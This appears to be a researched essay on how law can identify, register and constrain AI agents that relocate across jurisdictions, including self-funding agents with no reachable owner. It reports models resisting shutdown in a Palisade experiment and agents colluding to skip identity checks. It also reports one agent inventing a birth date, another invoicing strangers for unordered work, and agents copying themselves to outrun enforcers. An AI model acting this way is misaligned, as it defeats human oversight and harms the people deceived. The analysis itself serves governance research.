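Recognition lets a company make contracts and go to court, but it doesn't exempt the company from rules that depend on where its customers are, such as the GDPR. Recognition also lets people sue the company, but if all its money were in Argentina, a French driver who won in Paris would need an Argentine court to enforce the judgment.

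### A registered company run by AIs

Arbel, Salib and Goldstein think a better-designed company could make agents easier to control. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, they propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. Like any company, it could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its founders would have to disclose the humans who ultimately own it, and a public register would record any change in ownership.

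The government would also give each A-corp a digital key, which an agent would use to prove that it acted for the company and to spend the company's money. An insurer could check the key before sending any claims, much as a browser checks that a website is genuine. Registration would be compulsory in high-stakes fields such as finance and healthcare.

Agents need resources, above all computing power, to do anything, and the proposal relies on this. If those resources belong to a registered company, a court can confiscate them or attach conditions to their use. Arbel, Salib and Goldstein expect this to influence how the agents behave. If an agent holds the key, mistakes by any agent it recruits could lose the company's assets, so it has reason to choose its helpers carefully and limit what each can spend. Companies whose agents work against each other will run out of money and close. The proposal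 is meant to link agents to the humans behind them and to tell one agent from another.

The argument about closing down is weaker than it looks. Competition may favor A-corps whose agents share the same goals, but those goals could still harm everyone else. A well-organized fraud, for example, would survive until a court caught it. The threat of losing money also deters only agents that plan ahead and need the money for their goals.

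Arbel, Salib and Goldstein call Argentina's labeling rule "a label, not a leash" and object that the bill lacks registries, keys and disclosure of the real owners. This is partly unfair, because the draft sets up a national register, requires most companies to publish their members' names, and requires DAOs to identify their members. But a published member can be another company, and article 14 doesn't link a particular agent to the company it works for, so a driver cheated by an unidentified agent could search the register and still not know whom to sue.

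An A-corp could presumably move its registration abroad as other companies do, and another country could sell keys without asking who the owners were. The system would bind agents only if insurers, banks and cloud companies refused keys from such countries. An agent could leave its A-corp and keep running elsewhere, but it would lose the company's money and the key. The A-corp therefore adds little to an agent's relocation cost, but it can greatly increase the access the agent loses by moving.

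### Registration without personhood

In a paper summarized in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling agents. For two thousand years, the law has given personhood to things other than individual humans, including Roman associations, corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. In each case, humans held an office in which they could be questioned, prosecuted or replaced. AI agents reverse this arrangement because they can act without any legal status, and sometimes without an identifiable human in charge.

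Rajagopalan considers three situations: one firm both builds and uses an agent, one known firm builds it and another uses it, or nobody can identify the developer or the user. Rajagopalan tests each against five ways of assigning liability: the law of agency (which makes people answer for those who act for them), product liability, the liability of whole enterprises, negligence, and strict liability, which requires no fault. In the third situation, all five fail at some point because there is no one to hold responsible. Making the agent a legal person would only give a court a name for the defendant. The agent might still have no representative or assets, and the court might have no way to stop it.

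Rajagopalan instead proposes six layers of rules, taken from those for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and trucking companies. For the claims agent, they might work like this:

| Layer | What it could mean for the claims agent |
|---|---|
| Registration | Its owner enters it in a public register |
| Identification | It carries a number that insurers can see, like the one on an aircraft's tail |
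| Verification | Insurers can check that the number is genuine |
| Financial responsibility | Its owner has insurance or a deposit to pay for wrongly rejected claims |
| Lifecycle traceability | Records show each change of owner or model, and any copies |
| Suspension | An authority can order it to stop working |

The two proposals have much in common, including a public register and a way to identify agents. Rajagopalan's works better against shell companies, because insurance pays the victim even if the owner has no money. The New York court suggested the same solution for taxis. The A-corp has the advantage of giving the agent's assets a clear legal owner, but as described it requires no minimum amount of assets or insurance.

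Ships are an awkward model in one respect, since their owners can choose a lenient flag. Owners also often put each ship in its own company. When the Liberian-registered tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, the British government had trouble reaching its owner. The government's lawyers eventually served the claim by boarding another of the owner's tankers in Singapore and fixing the papers to its mast.

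Two years later, governments agreed on a convention that made owners of large oil tankers carry insurance. Countries that joined must check the insurance of any such tanker that uses their ports, wherever its owner has registered it. France could do the same with AI agents by forbidding its insurers to use uninsured claims agents, whether the agents' owners were in Dublin, Bermuda or Buenos Aires.

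## Whether identity, reputation and accounts survive a move

A French ban on uninsured claims agents would work only if insurers could tell which agent they were dealing with. Identifying an agent is harder than identifying a company, because an operator can copy an agent, change its model and rename it in an afternoon. If the claims agent moves from Dublin to Singapore, its old customers and the authorities need a way to tell whether the agent in Singapore is the same one.

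### Three tests of sameness

The agent in Singapore might count as the same agent because it runs on the same weights, has the same memory, or holds the same cryptographic key. The key is a secret number that the agent uses to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public number can check the signature. In hard cases, an agent meets some of these criteria but not others.

| Case | Same weights | Same memory | Same key |
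|---|---|---|---|
| A copy goes to Singapore while the original stays in Dublin | One agent | One agent at first, then two as their records diverge | One agent if both hold the key; otherwise only the holder counts |
| The operator replaces the model | A new agent | The same agent | The same agent |
| Two unrelated agents share a key | One agent if they run on the same model | Two agents | One agent |

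The weights test is the easiest to reject. Thousands of businesses may run Mistral Large 4, and nobody would blame all of them when one cheats its customers. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes a model's identity from an agent's, which also depends on its instructions, tools and credentials. It describes a scheme that puts a digital fingerprint of the model into the agent's identity document, so any change to the model voids that identity. Under that scheme, if the Dublin firm had switched models when Washington cut off Fable 5, its agent would have lost its identity the same evening.

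Memory is closer to what people usually mean by a continuing person. If a claims-handling agent in Dublin is copied to Singapore with its full log, the copy could carry on with every open claim. But if the original stays in Dublin, both are equally entitled to the past record, and within a day they will have handled different claims. An operator can also edit memory, and an insurer in Singapore would struggle to notice if somebody had deleted the complaints before the agent left.

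The key is the only one of the three that a stranger can easily check, so it matters most in practice. But a key can be copied, sold, stolen or shared. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6 percent of organizations run their agents on shared keys, while only 21.9 percent treat agents as having their own identities. If a firm's claims agent and marketing agent share a key, an outsider can't tell which of them made a payment, and the firm can't cancel the key for one without stopping both.

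A valid signature shows only that something with the key sent the message. Cowen and Pearson call the gap between whatever made a decision and whatever the law holds accountable the "incidence problem". Corporations have a version of this problem, since a company can replace every employee and remain the same company. It does so because a public register lists it as the same company and everyone relies on the register. An agent could have that continuity too, but only if somebody kept such a register and the agent's customers used it.

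### Thin and thick identity

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib distinguish two kinds of identity in *How to Count AIs*. Thin identity links an AI's actions to the human or company behind it. Thick identity picks out a set of AI processes that pursue one coherent set of goals, and so can respond to rewards and penalties as a unit. Courts need thin identity to make an owner pay, but would need thick identity to influence the agent itself. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think courts will have to influence agents directly because owners can't watch every decision their agents make.

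They illustrate thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty. If people always blame Anna for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If instead the twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, punishing only one still fails because the other can carry on for both, so the law has to punish them together.

If the Dublin agent and its copy in Singapore both pursue the firm's total fees, an Irish order that stops the Dublin agent achieves little, because the copy can take over its work. If each pursues only its own fees, the threat of such an order might deter the Dublin agent. The two cases could look identical from outside. *How to Count AIs* cites an experiment in which Palisade Research told models that a computer held their only copy and that they would never run again if it shut down. Models that had already resisted shutdown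 then resisted more. This suggests that some models treat a surviving copy as a partial substitute for themselves, but the warning also drew attention to survival, which alone might explain the result.

For now, enforcement depends almost entirely on thin identity, which survives the move to Singapore as long as the Dublin firm still signs the contracts. The firm's accounts with its bank and the model's developer also survive if both accept the new location.

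### Keeping a name or dropping it

Suppose a French regulator has ruled against the claims agent, and the agent moves to Singapore. It can keep its name, meaning the identifier and key that customers know, or take a new one. If it keeps the name, insurers in Singapore can see its three years of accurate work, but they can also see the ruling. The regulator can still publish the ruling under the agent's identifier, warn insurers, or ask the identifier's issuer to cancel it. If the agent drops the name, it escapes the ruling but loses its good record and has to replace any accounts and credentials that depended on the name.

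This dilemma is much sharper for some rules than others. An insurer anywhere would care that an agent had rejected valid claims, but hardly any insurer in Singapore would care that it had avoided an Irish levy on servers. A traceable record therefore helps enforce rules against conduct that customers dislike everywhere, but does little to enforce local taxes or rules that foreigners think are silly.

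An operator might also avoid the dilemma by buying a name with a clean record from someone else. Some agent registries make each identity a token that its owner can sell. The economist Steven Tadelis studied markets where less skilled businesses buy names from more skilled ones, and found that a good name then becomes a weaker sign of skill but still tells buyers something.

A new name does not always hide an agent's old one, either. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), researchers had AI agents search the web for the real people behind pseudonymous profiles, for $1 to $4 per profile. Investigators might link an agent's two names in a similar way, through its customers or payment accounts. Writing style would probably help less than it does with people, because so many agents run on the same few models.

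### Why free names are expensive

A new name can be free to create and still put its user at a disadvantage. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this with a game in which a large group of players meet in random pairs each round. Two players who cooperate get one point each. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets two points, and the partner loses one. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can see the full history of every name, and after each round a fixed share of players leave and newcomers replace them.

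When names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the last round. This stops working if players can freely change names, because a cheat can keep the gain and return as an apparent newcomer. Cooperation then depends on newcomers tolerating some exploitation by established players until they have a record of their own.

When 10 percent of players leave each round, established players must exploit newcomers in about 58 percent of rounds, so that a cheat who returns as a newcomer can expect to lose one point in dues, exactly what cheating gained. The average score falls from 1 point a round to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round. At 10 percent, the average is about 0.95, so each player loses roughly half a point over an average stay of ten rounds.

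Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does much better in a large group whose members occasionally make mistakes. Players might, for example, agree to trust newcomers unless somebody cheated in the previous round. But among thousands of players, somebody would cheat by mistake in almost every round, so players would still distrust newcomers nearly all the time.

Newcomers to real markets face worse terms in several ways. New sellers on the auction site eBay may have to accept lower prices, and newcomers who swapped collectible cards online had to send theirs first. An insurer might give an unknown claims agent only small claims, have an employee check each decision, and pay the agent late.

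Enforcement is easier in the game than in the real world because each player uses one name at a time. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) notes that the same operator may be able to run many agents under different names at once if identities are easy to create.

Friedman and Resnick consider two remedies. The first is an entry fee that makes a new name expensive, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats also keeps out honest people with little money. They prefer the second, in which each person gets a single permanent pseudonym for each field of activity from an intermediary. The intermediary checks who the person is but can't see which pseudonym they use. This could work for AI agents if each owner got only one pseudonym per field, but not if each agent could claim one, because an operator can make as many agents as it likes. The size of the field would then determine how widely a bad record applied.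 An owner who moved from Dublin to Munich would keep the same record if insurers across Europe recognized the pseudonym, but not if only Irish insurers did.

### Paying a fine or starting again

Suppose one person in Dublin runs the claims agent through a Bermuda shell company and makes €20,000 a month in profit. If a regulator fines the company, the owner can pay the fine, or abandon the company and start again with a new one and a new name for the agent.

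Insurers send no work to the new name for three months and half the usual amount for the next six. Each period costs the owner €60,000 in lost profit. A new company and new accounts cost €5,000, which brings the total cost of starting again to €125,000. The owner would pay a fine of €80,000 but would start again to avoid one of €300,000. If the regulator can't find the owner, raising the fine above €125,000 adds no deterrence.

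The owner may also be able to take other people's money when leaving. *Tempting the Agent* examines this temptation. If an insurer lets the agent hold €200,000 for paying claims, and starting again costs the owner €125,000, the owner gains €75,000 by taking the money and doing so. The insurer can remove the temptation by keeping the balance below €125,000 or by making the payments itself.

Copying an agent makes a fresh start cheaper if the owner plans ahead. A copy could work for a few small insurers under a second name and build a good record within a year. If the owner later had to abandon the main name and lost only one month's profit, the largest fine worth paying would fall to about €20,000. A human firm could also prepare a second business, but it would have to pay a second staff. The spare agent would cost little to run, but it would need real customers, who may ask who owns it.

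### Agent IDs in 2026

No common system for identifying agents existed in 2026. Inside a company, the most mature method gives each running program a short-lived certificate after checking details such as which software it is running and on which cloud machine. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block already uses this method. The claims agent's certificate might therefore not work in Singapore, but the Dublin firm could register the new machine and issue another, which somebody who had stolen the agent's files could not do. The firm can also cut off a single agent by refusing to renew its certificate.

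These certificates are less useful to outsiders, who have no reason to trust the company that issued them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes "know-your-agent" checks, modeled on the checks banks make on customers, which would show an agent's identity, whom it acts for and what it may do. But platforms for business agents increasingly issue their own identifiers in their own formats. Microsoft, for example, opened a public preview of its Entra Agent ID in November 2025. According to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026), nobody has settled whether an agent from one platform can prove its identity and reputation on another. An agent may therefore lose its record when it changes platforms, even within the same country.

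Open registries are meant to solve this problem by letting any agent register and any customer leave feedback. The best known uses ERC-8004, a standard that went live in January 2026 on the Ethereum blockchain (a public record that many computers keep jointly). The registry has no central operator, so it isn't obvious whom a government could order to remove an agent.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all 173,473 agent registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May. Only 3 percent of the agents on Ethereum had a valid registration file and offered at least one service, compared with 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base.

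The feedback was worse. Reviewers didn't need to have hired the agent, and a typical review cost 5.5 cents to post on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other blockchains. *AgentValve* (2026) cites the same study's finding that more than 98 percent of reviews had neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. Xiong and colleagues flagged 91 percent of the reviewers on Base as apparently coordinated fake accounts, and removing their reviews left 87 percent of the rated agents there with no valid feedback.

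The standard also puts almost no limit on scores. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews with an average of 99.9, and one review of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. The standard includes a warning that users should choose which reviewers to count, but no system for rating reviewers existed yet. For agents registered on more than one blockchain, scores showed no significant correlation between blockchains. If reputation doesn't carry over between three registries that use the same standard, it is unlikely to carry over when an agent moves from Dublin to Singapore. An insurer would do better to ignore these scores and ask for references, a deposit or a known owner.

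Governments have begun work on official systems for identifying agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer and certificates, and that a Chinese standards committee is drafting a code for identifying agents. Singapore advises organizations to track individual agents and establish who is accountable for each. American standards agencies have started similar projects.

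*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three levels of registration. The lowest gives an agent a unique identifier, the middle one adds legal protections, and the highest requires a surety bond, a guarantee that money will be available if the agent causes harm. The bond would make it more expensive to start over under a new identity, much as an entry fee does.

If Ireland cancelled the claims agent's registration, an insurer in Singapore would find out only by checking the Irish register. Software can also fail to make such checks. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes an experiment with digital credentials in which AI agents occasionally agreed between themselves to skip the identity check. Cowen and Pearson suggest that companies renting out computing power should be the first to require credentials. They concede that privately owned hardware, stolen credentials and uncooperative providers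 would leave gaps.

### Companies that start again

Companies change their names too, but this rarely hides much of their past. Ireland's company register keeps the same number for a renamed company and lists its earlier names, so its debts and court rulings stay with it. eBay similarly made feedback follow users who changed their names, but Friedman and Resnick point out that users could get around this by registering again with a new email address.

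For a firm, the closest thing to registering again is to dissolve the company and found another. The owners of the Dublin claims firm could close it on Friday and open a new one on Monday. The new company wouldn't normally owe the old one's debts, though courts in some countries make it pay if it is plainly the same business. It would need new contracts, a new bank account and a new credit history. But it could employ the same forty people, and insurers who knew them might send work fairly soon. A regulator would also have little trouble recognizing the firm by its staff.

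The law can also restrict what a company's directors do after it fails. If an Irish company fails and can't pay its debts, a court can restrict its directors for five years unless they acted honestly and responsibly. During that time they may run another private company only if its shareholders have put in at least €100,000. British law generally bars directors of a failed company from using its name or a similar one for five years. These rules work because directors can't replace their legal identity as easily as they can replace a company.

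Once the authorities identify the person who runs the claims agent through a Bermuda shell, that person is in the same position. If nobody can find an owner, the agent still loses its customers for a while when it changes its name, but a court has no director to restrict.

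## Agents that pay for themselves and have no reachable owner

The untethered claims agent has no owner anyone can find, but somebody may still be paying for its computing, and the agent stops when that person stops paying. An agent that earned enough to pay its own bills would not depend on anyone in this way. Such an agent is the strongest case for the claim that no single enforcer can bind agents, and researchers now have some evidence on how close agents are to supporting themselves.

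### Four levels of independence

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao, Zhang and Song define a self-sovereign agent by four properties. It works without a person supervising it. It earns and spends enough money to keep itself running without a permanent sponsor. It can move or copy itself to other computers, so that no one company or government can easily shut it down. And it can change its methods when conditions change. They expect agents to acquire these properties in stages:

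| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out long tasks with a sponsor's accounts, computing and money | The sponsor |
| 2 | Holds its own money and covers its own costs | The company that hosts it, however much money it has |
| 3 | Starts copies elsewhere and passes its memory and keys to them | Shutdowns that outpace the copying, or a change that ends its income |
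| 4 | Also revises its own strategies and code | No single actor, in theory |

An agent that pays for itself can still have a reachable owner. The Dublin firm's claims agent, for example, could cover all its own bills and still belong to the firm. Qu and colleagues expect developers to start with agents that share a wallet with them or send them part of the surplus, because developers profit from those arrangements. Investigators could trace the payments, so the earliest self-funding agents will probably have owners who can be found.

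### Covering the bills

An agent reaches level 2 only if its expected income covers its operating costs: the model, outside tools, servers and storage, payment fees, and failed attempts. Agents usually rent computing by paying for each token a model reads or writes. Contrary Research's *Token Costs Threaten Frontier Lab Dominance* gives prices from June 2026 that differ greatly between models.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) provides a realistic figure for token use. It describes seven agents that each tried to make money for 72 hours. Together they read 274 million tokens and wrote 7.2 million, or about 13 million read and 340,000 written per agent per day. The table shows what a month at that rate would cost.

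| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Cost of one agent for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14 | $0.28 | $58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 | $2,270 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 | $4,430 |

Servers and tools would add to these bills, while the discounts many providers give for repeated text would lower them. An agent using DeepSeek's model could run on about $2 a day plus hosting, so it would need some income but wouldn't have to be good at business. However, cheaper models generally do worse work.

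The Remote Labor Index measures whether agents can do paid work. Its 240 projects come from the freelance site Upwork and include floor plans and animated advertisements. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a best score of 2.5 percent, from the index's launch in October 2025. That figure is badly out of date, since the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts Claude Fable 5 at 15.8 percent. Clark (2026) reported the result as 16.1 percent in *Import AI 464* in July.

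Human freelancers charged an average of $633 for these projects, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. An agent that took projects at random and collected the full price for each success would expect to earn $16 per attempt at a 2.5 percent success rate and $100 at 15.8 percent. But the testers also raised the spending limit per project, from $30 to $150 for Fable 5, and an agent that spent the full $150 would still lose $50 per attempt. Fable 5 probably spent less than that on many projects. However, half the projects cost $200 or less, and if it succeeded mostly on the cheaper ones, it would earn well under $100 per attempt.

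An agent could do better by choosing its jobs. As *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out, it needs to be profitable only in some narrow line of work and some of the time. If it succeeded at half of the $200 logo designs it attempted, it could spend almost $100 on each attempt without losing money. However, agents are bad at judging whether their work is good enough. The Center for AI Safety found them too optimistic about their own output, and the AI judge it built accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3 percent.

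### What agents have earned

The index leaves out finding and dealing with clients, which has been the hard part in real businesses. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, agents started fifteen online businesses, and each lost between $18 and $503. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five, with $1,000 in capital per business. Together they made 12 sales worth $826 and lost $2,742, not counting computing costs. Astra sold nothing but had the smallest losses because it spent little.

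Fable 5.2 lost an average of $203 per business, but it was closer to breaking even than it might seem. It spent about $1,710 in total and took in $698. Only 1.7 percent of the clicks on its advertisements led to a purchase, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. At 4 percent, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, nearly enough to cover everything except the computing and the cost of filling the extra orders. The trial also lasted only three days, and most new businesses run by people would lose money in that time too.

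The seven agents in the Bottleneck Labs trial did worse. They spent about $2,800 on models and $360 on other things, and no customer paid them anything. In Bottleneck Labs' earlier trial, *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, one agent took over an existing iPhone app for 24 hours and lost $447. Agents do much better with simulated customers. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra finished a simulated year of running vending machines with an average of $15,515. That is weak evidence about real earnings, because the same developer's newer model did poorly with real customers. Weak sales skills may not be the only problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

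A few agents have reportedly earned money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, or roughly 10 cents a post. If each post took 2,000 tokens, writing it would cost 10 cents with Fable 5 but about a twentieth of a cent with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The agent could therefore easily have paid for that week's computing if it used a cheap model.

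The other example is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Its holdings reached $1 million on paper in 2024, mostly through gifts. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, and other people sent it a joke cryptocurrency that then rose sharply in value. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, stayed closely involved, so it was neither untethered nor independent. But the case shows that the income condition is incomplete, because an agent with savings doesn't need to earn anything. At $58 a month, Andreessen's gift would pay for about 70 years of DeepSeek's tokens.

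These cases suggest that an agent can earn enough to pay for cheap computing when a person has set up its accounts. Doing so for months without relying on any person's accounts would be much harder. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (April 2026) describes such agents as a near-term possibility but states that fully self-sovereign ones did not yet exist. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes future agents that would own assets and have identities independent of any human operator.

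Andon Labs gave each business an American bank account, a debit card and a way to take card payments. An untethered agent could not lawfully get any of these for itself. According to Faisal, even with that help the agents ran into forms that asked for a date of birth. Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false one, while Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up.

### Replacing copies that enforcers shut down

Level 3 requires, as described earlier, that new copies appear faster than enforcers shut down old ones. New copies cost money, so the agents need income. Suppose a new copy costs $50 to set up, and each running copy has $10 left over every month. Each copy can then pay for one new copy every five months, so the group can replace at most 20 percent of its members a month. If enforcers shut down 25 percent a month, a group of 100 shrinks to about 54 in a year.

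Enforcers can therefore weaken the group without finding more of its servers. If they halved each copy's surplus by persuading customers or payment companies to stop dealing with the group, it could replace only 10 percent of its copies a month. But a group with large savings could keep replacing copies for a long time.

Cowen and Pearson worry that repeated shutdowns would favor the agents best able to survive them, much as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. This could happen only if copies differed and passed on their differences, so the concern is serious for level 4 agents, which revise their own code, but much less so for identical copies of one downloaded model.

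### Buying computing from people

Even an agent with plenty of money has to buy computing, hardware and energy. Cowen and Pearson argue that these are what agents need most, and that they are "sold by humans, for human money", through channels the law can reach. Agents could invent their own currency, but it would be worthless to them unless somebody accepted it in exchange for those things. Money kept outside the legal system is also hard to use, because its holder can't safely buy property, enforce a contract or leave the money with a bank. Cowen and Pearson therefore expect most agents to prefer working within the legal system if it lets them in.

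They also doubt that untethered agents would be rich. If agents are all very good at the same work, competition among them will lower the price of what they sell and raise the price of the computing they all need.

The argument is more convincing for large purchases than for small ones. Some companies already sell model use and server time for cryptocurrency, as *Self-Sovereign Agent* notes, so an agent that needs $58 of computing a month may not have to convert its cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Governments can order those companies to check their customers. They can also ask the issuers of the main dollar-backed cryptocurrencies to freeze coins, which the issuers regularly do, but they can't do this with Bitcoin because it has no issuer.

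Cowen and Pearson acknowledge that uncooperative hosts and private hardware would leave gaps. Checks on customers work best while a few large companies own most of the computing, as they do now. But a single agent needs so little computing that one careless provider is enough to run it, though ten million agents would need far more than careless providers are likely to have.

An agent that runs on private hardware avoids checks at cloud companies but loses much of its mobility. The machine has an address and an electricity bill, and somebody has to house and repair it. That person may not legally own the agent, but officials can question them and unplug the machine.

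The hardest objection to answer is that agents can hire people as fronts. An agent that can pay someone to buy hardware can also pay someone to open a bank account, which makes a law that treats agents differently from people very hard to enforce. Courts can hold the front liable, but the front may have too little money to compensate a victim. Fronts are also risky for the agent, because it can't sue one who keeps its money. Criminals have the same problem and still find people to launder money for them, so the risk would make fronts expensive but wouldn't rule them out.

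Cowen and Pearson concede that such checks would mainly catch agents that were already mostly law-abiding. The checks could still make operating outside the law more expensive, since each provider that complies leaves the remaining agents with one fewer seller.

### The comparison with stateless ships

Rajagopalan proposes a registration scheme for agents that borrows from shipping. He suggests that the law treat an unregistered agent as a "stateless vessel, presumptively unlawful" (quoted in Cowen and Pearson). Any provider that follows the law could then refuse to serve such an agent.

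On the high seas, normally only the country where a ship is registered may stop it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes an exception for ships without a nationality, which a warship of any country may board. The United States claims the right to then prosecute the crew, while other countries think this requires some further connection to the ship. A stateless ship therefore has less freedom than a registered one, because it has no country of registration to protect it from being stopped by others.

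This part of the comparison fails because agents have no equivalent of the high seas. An agent runs on a machine in some country's territory, or on a satellite that some country has registered. A French warship may board a stateless tanker on the high seas, but French police may not enter a data center in Singapore to switch off an unregistered agent. They need Singapore's help, as they would with a registered one. A treaty could oblige countries to help each other, but calling the agent stateless wouldn't create that duty.

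The comparison with ships also fails when somebody wants compensation. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay the people it harmed, even if nobody knows who owns it. A court that seized the server of a self-funding agent with no reachable owner would usually get a machine that belongs to an innocent hosting company and a copy of a model that anyone can download for free. The agent's money would be the only thing worth taking, and the court might not be able to reach it.

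Refusing service carries over much better from ships to agents. A cloud company can turn away an unregistered agent, just as a port can turn away a ship without papers. But Bouyayachen's *Is the Captain a Code?* describes "dark fleets" of ships that hide their owners and broadcast false positions to get around sanctions. One such tanker, the Pablo, exploded off Malaysia in 2023 with no known insurer. Tankers are huge and slow, yet these still find work because some buyers want sanctioned oil. Untethered agents are much harder to detect, and would probably also find customers for things law-abiding agents wouldn't sell.

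### Mobile or merely excluded

An untethered agent that pays for itself can relocate at very low cost. It also loses little access when it moves, mainly because it had little to start with. For example, a French insurer needs a contractor it can sue, and the GDPR requires it to have a binding contract with anyone who handles drivers' data on its behalf. The insurer therefore can't lawfully send claims to an agent with no owner, whether the agent is in Dublin or Singapore, so the agent has no claims work for the rules on claims handling to affect.

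The only lawful work left to such an agent is work where nobody asks who is doing it, such as writing blog posts or trading cryptocurrency. The agent is mobile when it does this work, and a country that wanted to tax or regulate it would have few ways to enforce its rules. The sums involved have been small so far, apart from gifts and speculation.

Exclusion gives much less protection against fraud and hacking, because the victims don't choose to deal with the agent. In the Bottleneck Labs trial, email services blocked advertising from an agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, and the agent then sent strangers $12,350 in invoices for work they hadn't ordered. Bottleneck Labs noticed and cancelled the invoices, but an agent with no reachable owner would have nobody to do that. *Self-Sovereign Agent* warns that even agents built for harmless purposes may drift toward crime if it pays better.

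Shutting agents out of lawful business may make this worse. Cowen and Pearson cite Salib and Goldstein's argument that an agent with its own goals and no lawful way to pursue them has little reason to cooperate with people. An enforcer can threaten to cut a registered agent off from its customers and bank account, but that threat doesn't work on an agent that never had them.

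## When one enforcer's rules become optional

Most agents will have customers to lose, and a comparison of costs shows which of them a given rule can hold. A rule is optional for an actor if the actor can make some move that removes the rule's connecting factor, and if

yearly saving > (relocation cost ÷ years of benefit) + yearly access loss

The saving is the cost of the home rules minus the cost of the destination's rules. Dividing the one-time relocation cost by the number of years the actor expects to benefit gives a yearly cost.

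Suppose that complying with the European Union's rules costs each of the three test cases €100,000 a year, and that the destination has no such rules. To escape all the rules, an actor has to move its work out of Europe and give up its European customers. The Dublin claims firm would spend €150,000 on the move, or €30,000 a year over five years, and lose €400,000 a year in profit from French and German insurers. Its owned agent would lose the same business but cost only €5,000 to move, mostly for tests and paperwork. The untethered agent can't lawfully get claims work, so assume it earns €40,000 a year in Europe from odd jobs such as writing blog posts. The table gives the results in thousands of euros a year.

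| | Saving | Relocation cost | Access loss | Net gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims firm | 100 | 30 | 400 | −330 |
| Owned agent | 100 | 1 | 400 | −301 |
| Untethered agent | 100 | 1 | 40 | +59 |

Only the untethered agent leaves, because it has so little business in Europe. Cheap copying cuts the relocation cost from 30 to 1, but the firm's total cost of leaving is 430, so saving 29 doesn't change its decision. If nobody can trace the untethered agent, it might stay and ignore the rules, since moving would mainly protect its server from the police.

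### When the owned agent would leave too

The owned agent leaves if losing access would cost it less than 99 a year, whereas the firm leaves only if the loss would be below 70. For example, a business with 80 a year at stake in Europe would stay if people did the work but leave if an agent did, because the agent is cheap to copy.

Access loss also depends on how well the enforcer can keep out an actor that has left. If some European insurers quietly kept sending claims to Singapore, the owner would lose only part of the 400. The owned agent would leave if Europe could block less than about 25 percent of that business, and the firm would leave if Europe could block less than 17.5 percent. An enforcer with a large market but poor control over access to it may therefore lose both the agent and the firm.

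Temporary rules widen the gap in mobility between agents and firms. If the owner expects a rule to last only one year, the whole relocation cost, 150 for the firm and 5 for the agent, falls in that year. Leaving would save 100 but lose 50 in access, so the agent would still leave, while the firm would wait for the rule to expire.

Governments can restore some of the cost that copying removes. The €1 million exit tax in the earlier example would add 200 a year to the owned agent's relocation cost. If rules at the destination cost 70 a year, the saving from moving drops to 30, and even the untethered agent stays.

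An owner can also leave one copy in Europe for European customers and move the rest of the work abroad. Suppose 25 of the 100 comes from applying European rules to work for customers in Asia. The owner could save that 25 by spending 1 on a second copy, without losing any customers. A firm that had to pay 30 a year for a second office would lose money by doing the same. So agents make it easier to confine an enforcer's rules to its own market, even when owners still have to follow those rules there.

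### What the rule depends on

In the example, escaping every European rule at once costs 400. Escaping a single rule may cost much less, depending on its connecting factor. The next table assumes that changing a registration costs 2 a year and keeps the other figures the same.

| Rule depends on | Move that ends it | Yearly cost to the firm | Yearly cost to the owned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Register elsewhere | 2 | 2 |
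| Place of running | Do the work elsewhere | 30 | 1 |
| Place of effect | Stop serving customers there | 400 | 400 |

Each figure is also the most a rule can cost before the actor leaves. Agents lower that limit only for rules about where the work happens, from 30 to 1. The Irish levy on servers, at €5,000 a year, falls between those two limits, so the human firm would pay it and the agent's owner would not.

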